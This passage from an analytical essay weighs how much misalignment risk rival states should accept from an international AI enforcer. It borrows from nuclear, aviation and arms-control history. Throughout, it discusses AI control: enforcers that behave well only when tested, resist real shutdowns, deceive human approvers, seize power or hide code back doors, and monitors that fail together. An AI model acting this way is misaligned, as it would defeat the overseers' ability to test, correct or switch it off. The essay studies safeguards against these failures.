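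Engineers usually work with simpler targets. Kadak puts the target for reactor core damage at less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives once in 100,000 years for a large early release of radioactivity. The NRC describes its safety goals as "goals" rather than limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

The standard for aircraft comes from the accident record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and the aim became fewer than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may happen no more than about once in a billion hours. The US FAA rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as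 one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type.

An enforcer that met the target of one accident in 10 million hours would have just under a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident during ten years of continuous operation. That risk may be tolerable for a crash that kills 300 people. To keep the expected number of deaths the same for a failure that could kill eight billion, regulators would have to make the target more than 20 million times stricter.

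The practice of dividing up the risk does carry over. If the states set a 1 per cent ceiling for the enforcer, accidental misalignment, sabotage and theft must each be given a share of that 1 per cent. It also makes sense to demand more safety where a failure would do more harm, as both industries do.

The numbers themselves are much less useful. Engineers can test a valve until it breaks and learn from thousands of others, whereas the states would have one enforcer and perhaps one chance. Unlike a valve, the enforcer might detect that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. An airline can avoid the risk from a doubtful aircraft by grounding it, but states that refuse a doubtful enforcer still face the race. A very strict ceiling might therefore protect them from the enforcer while leaving them in greater danger overall.

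### Compton's three in a million

Compton's limit for the first atomic test comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, told her he would have stopped if the chance of a nuclear reaction burning up the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on. Later accounts sometimes give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

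The physicist Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, disputed the story and said the reaction was impossible. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller supports him. They calculated that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than it could produce it, so the fire would go out. They did not estimate odds, and the figure of three in a million probably never came from a real calculation.

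Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate an equivalent figure, the probability that a race to build very powerful AI ends with people losing control. Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues call this the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), and Tegmark has put it above 90 per cent. A company that had to publish such a figure and its working would at least expose its assumptions to criticism, and governments could demand the same of anyone who built an enforcer.

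However, the bomb's designers could rely on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems acquire their aims. An AI system, unlike the atmosphere, may also have a reason to hide how it would behave. A figure of three in a million for an enforcer would at present mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. Compton's limit also applied to a test that America could have cancelled without making the same catastrophe more likely.

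### Whose tolerance counts?

The chance of misalignment a state should accept depends on the risk it faces without an enforcer. Suppose A is winning the race and sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe for itself without an enforcer, while B is behind and sees 40 per cent. If an aligned enforcer would leave each with a 5 per cent risk and a misaligned one would certainly ruin both, A should accept up to about a 5 per cent chance of misalignment and B up to about 37 per cent. If both agreed that the actual chance was 10 per cent, B would sign and A would refuse. Since an agreement needs both states, the lower threshold sets the limit unless B can offer A something else in return.

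The two states also fear different things. Suppose both see a 4 per cent chance that training has gone wrong by accident, and each sees a 6 per cent chance that the other has planted a hidden loyalty. Each knows that it has planted nothing, so each puts the total risk at about 10 per cent. A third country has to count possible sabotage by either state, which brings its total to about 15 per cent, though it may live under the enforcer too.

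Countries outside the deal have their own baselines. Some would suffer badly from a war between A and B, and might welcome an enforcer that neither rival wanted. Others might get through such a war fairly well but could not escape a hostile enforcer. The NRC's goals for reactors protect people who live near a plant whether or not they use its electricity, and outsiders have a similar claim to protection. A and B could act on it by giving other countries access to the audits and a vote on whether to renew the enforcer's mandate. This would slow negotiations, and each rival would have to persuade more people that the enforcer was not secretly working for it.

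#### The Baruch Plan

Rival powers have rejected an enforcer before. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* recounts how American leaders decided soon after Hiroshima that someone had to control the new weapon. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An International Atomic Development Authority would take over every phase of the development and use of atomic energy, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

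The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing to ban and destroy atomic weapons before settling the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

SIPRI's *Verification* stresses that the first important quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over disarmament was about how controls should relate to eliminating the weapons, rather than how much inspection was needed. Moscow would have had to open its territory while America still had the only bombs. It also expected America's friends to hold a majority in the new authority, so its main worry was whom the authority would serve, however competent the staff. And Moscow's position without the authority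 was better than Washington may have supposed, since Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Distrust may not be the whole explanation. The same book, by Allan Krass, opens with a warning that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Similarly, a government that expected to win the AI race could cite doubts about an enforcer's alignment when it didn't want any enforcer. One way to find out is to ask the government in advance what evidence would change its mind.

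### A weaker machine can be a better one

The break-even formula compares having an enforcer with having none, but the states could also install an enforcer with fewer powers. Limits on its powers usually reduce c, the chance that a misaligned enforcer causes a catastrophe, or k, how bad that catastrophe would be. But these limits also tend to raise r, the risk that remains if the enforcer is aligned, because a weaker enforcer deters less.

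An AI verifier has the smallest role because it can only report. Suppose an aligned verifier would leave a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, because governments would sometimes fail to act on its reports, while a misaligned one would mislead them and raise the chance to 25 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent with no machine. The table compares the verifier with the full enforcer from the earlier example.

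| Chance of misalignment | Risk with full enforcer | Risk with verifier | Risk with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 30% | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| 70% | 72% | 21% | 20% |

On these invented numbers, the verifier is worth having until the chance of misalignment reaches about 62 per cent, and the full enforcer until it reaches about 16 per cent. But the full enforcer is better than the verifier only below about 8.5 per cent, so that is the threshold for handing over force if a decent verifier is available.

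The verifier loses its advantage if nobody acts on its reports. If a state could gain an unbeatable lead before its rivals responded, r would be close to q, the risk with no machine, and even a perfectly honest verifier would help little. The case for an enforcer is strongest in that situation.

#### Human approval of force

The states could let the machine recommend force but require human officials to approve it. This lowers c, because a misaligned enforcer would have to deceive or bypass the officials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action taken through a verification system. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and requiring human approval here would extend that principle.

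The harm from waiting for human approval depends on the breach. A forbidden training run may last for weeks, so a day's wait does little harm, but an attack by autonomous weapons might leave only minutes to respond. The enforcer could be allowed to pause a data centre for three days on its own, while people decide on any action that would be irreversible.

Requiring approval for the use of force weakens deterrence if the accused state has a vote, because it can protect itself as a permanent member of the Security Council does. The people who approve force also need to see the evidence, some of which will be secret. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre from which each human assessor could send out only a single yes or no. Assessors would still remember what they saw, so in extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years. Their approval is a much weaker safeguard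 if the AI enforcer has selected everything they see.

#### An expiring mandate

A mandate that expires gives a misaligned enforcer less time to act, which lowers c. If the enforcer had a 10 per cent chance of seizing power each year, the chance would be 27 per cent over three years and 88 per cent over twenty. Expiry would also lower k, by ending bad rule, if it still worked after the enforcer had begun to abuse its position. That requires the enforcer's power to lapse without its cooperation, for example because its chips need new codes that only people can issue.

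Deterrence would weaken towards the end of the term, when a state might hide its preparations and wait for the term to expire. The enforcer might also have a reason to act early if it expected the states not to renew its term. Renewals can also fail through ordinary delay. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired in December 2009, and its successor did not enter into force until February 2011. Russia and America got through those 14 months safely, but they had 15 years of inspections behind them and their arsenals were not changing quickly.

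#### An off-switch

Suppose the states could switch off a misaligned enforcer in time in 80 per cent of cases, and would then face the original 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The expected loss from a misaligned enforcer would fall from 1 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the break-even probability of misalignment would rise from 16 to 48 per cent. Few other measures would raise it as much for a powerful enforcer.

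It is hard to decide who may use the off switch. If either state can switch the enforcer off alone, a state that plans to cheat will switch it off first, which raises r. If both must agree, a misaligned enforcer needs to win over only one of them to stay on. A possible compromise is to let either state use the switch but have every monitored data centre stop at the same moment, so that neither state gains a head start. The shutdown would still cost both economies a great deal, and a hidden data centre would keep running.

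It would be hard to show that the switch works 80 per cent of the time, since a misaligned machine might cooperate with every drill and still resist a real shutdown. The states can be more confident in the switch if people control the power supply and the machine has no weapons to defend it with than if the switch is only a command in the enforcer's own software.

### Several enforcers instead of one

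Requiring two separately built machines to agree before either can use force lowers p, the effective chance of misalignment. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 1 per cent. If half of each machine's risk comes from a flaw in methods that both developers used, the chance that both are misaligned rises to about 5.3 per cent.

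Enforcement also becomes easier to block. If the flaws are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the two machines is misaligned and could refuse to act against a cheat, which raises r. Having three machines decide by majority would reduce this problem but make it somewhat more likely that misaligned machines win the vote.

Calculations of this kind have a long history in arms control. Milburn and Watman argued that a new Soviet weapon would pass through four visible stages. If America had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one, it would miss all four only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). That figure is correct only if the chances are independent, and they may not be, because a trick that hid the weapon from American satellites at one stage might well hide it at the next.

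Programs written by separate teams also tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made equivalent mistakes.

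AI models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Neither study measured hidden aims, so we can't infer from them how often two enforcers would be misaligned together. But they make it unsafe to assume that two enforcers would fail independently just because they come from different countries.

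Two machines with different flaws may still be poor at checking each other. If they share responsibility for spotting problems, each might check less carefully and leave the work to the other. Rival states could try to prevent this by giving one machine the sole job of looking for faults in the other.

That may not be enough if the machine under inspection is more capable. Engels and colleagues tested oversight in several games and estimated how well a chain of AI overseers would do against a system strong enough to beat the weakest overseer about ten times out of eleven in a general contest of ability. They put the chance of success at 52 per cent in debates but only 10 per cent when the stronger system hid back doors in code. A real inspector would have more tools than a player in these games, but states would need it to do something close to finding a hidden back door.

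States may gain more from using different kinds of checks than from adding more AI systems of the same kind. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including security features in the chips, separate sensors attached to those chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence services. A flaw in how AI is trained would not affect a power meter or a whistleblower. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and there will be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over the work. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 listed contributors to Google's Gemini, and a secret project run mostly by AI agents might need far fewer people.

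### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

States could also do without a central enforcer and have each government use AI agents that refuse orders to breach the treaty. These agents would have no power over other countries, so a misaligned one would have less opportunity to rule every country, which lowers c. The agents could also lower q by making ordinary cheating harder.

*Treaty-Following AI* explains why this matters more as governments automate. Officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government. A rival government would struggle to tell a deliberate violation from one the other government never wanted, and would probably assume it was deliberate.

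Inspectors would have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones the states had approved, but they might not need to read every order, so governments could keep more of their secrets. This arrangement would deter less, because agents that refuse to cheat can't stop a government from assigning the job to people or secretly running an unapproved model, and they can't punish it afterwards.

The makers of AI agents that refuse to violate agreements face the same alignment problem as the makers of an enforcer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that building such agents is probably feasible with current AI, given substantial effort and a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult with future systems. Governments could therefore try these agents now in areas such as export controls, where a wrongful refusal or a missed breach would be embarrassing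 but easy to recover from.
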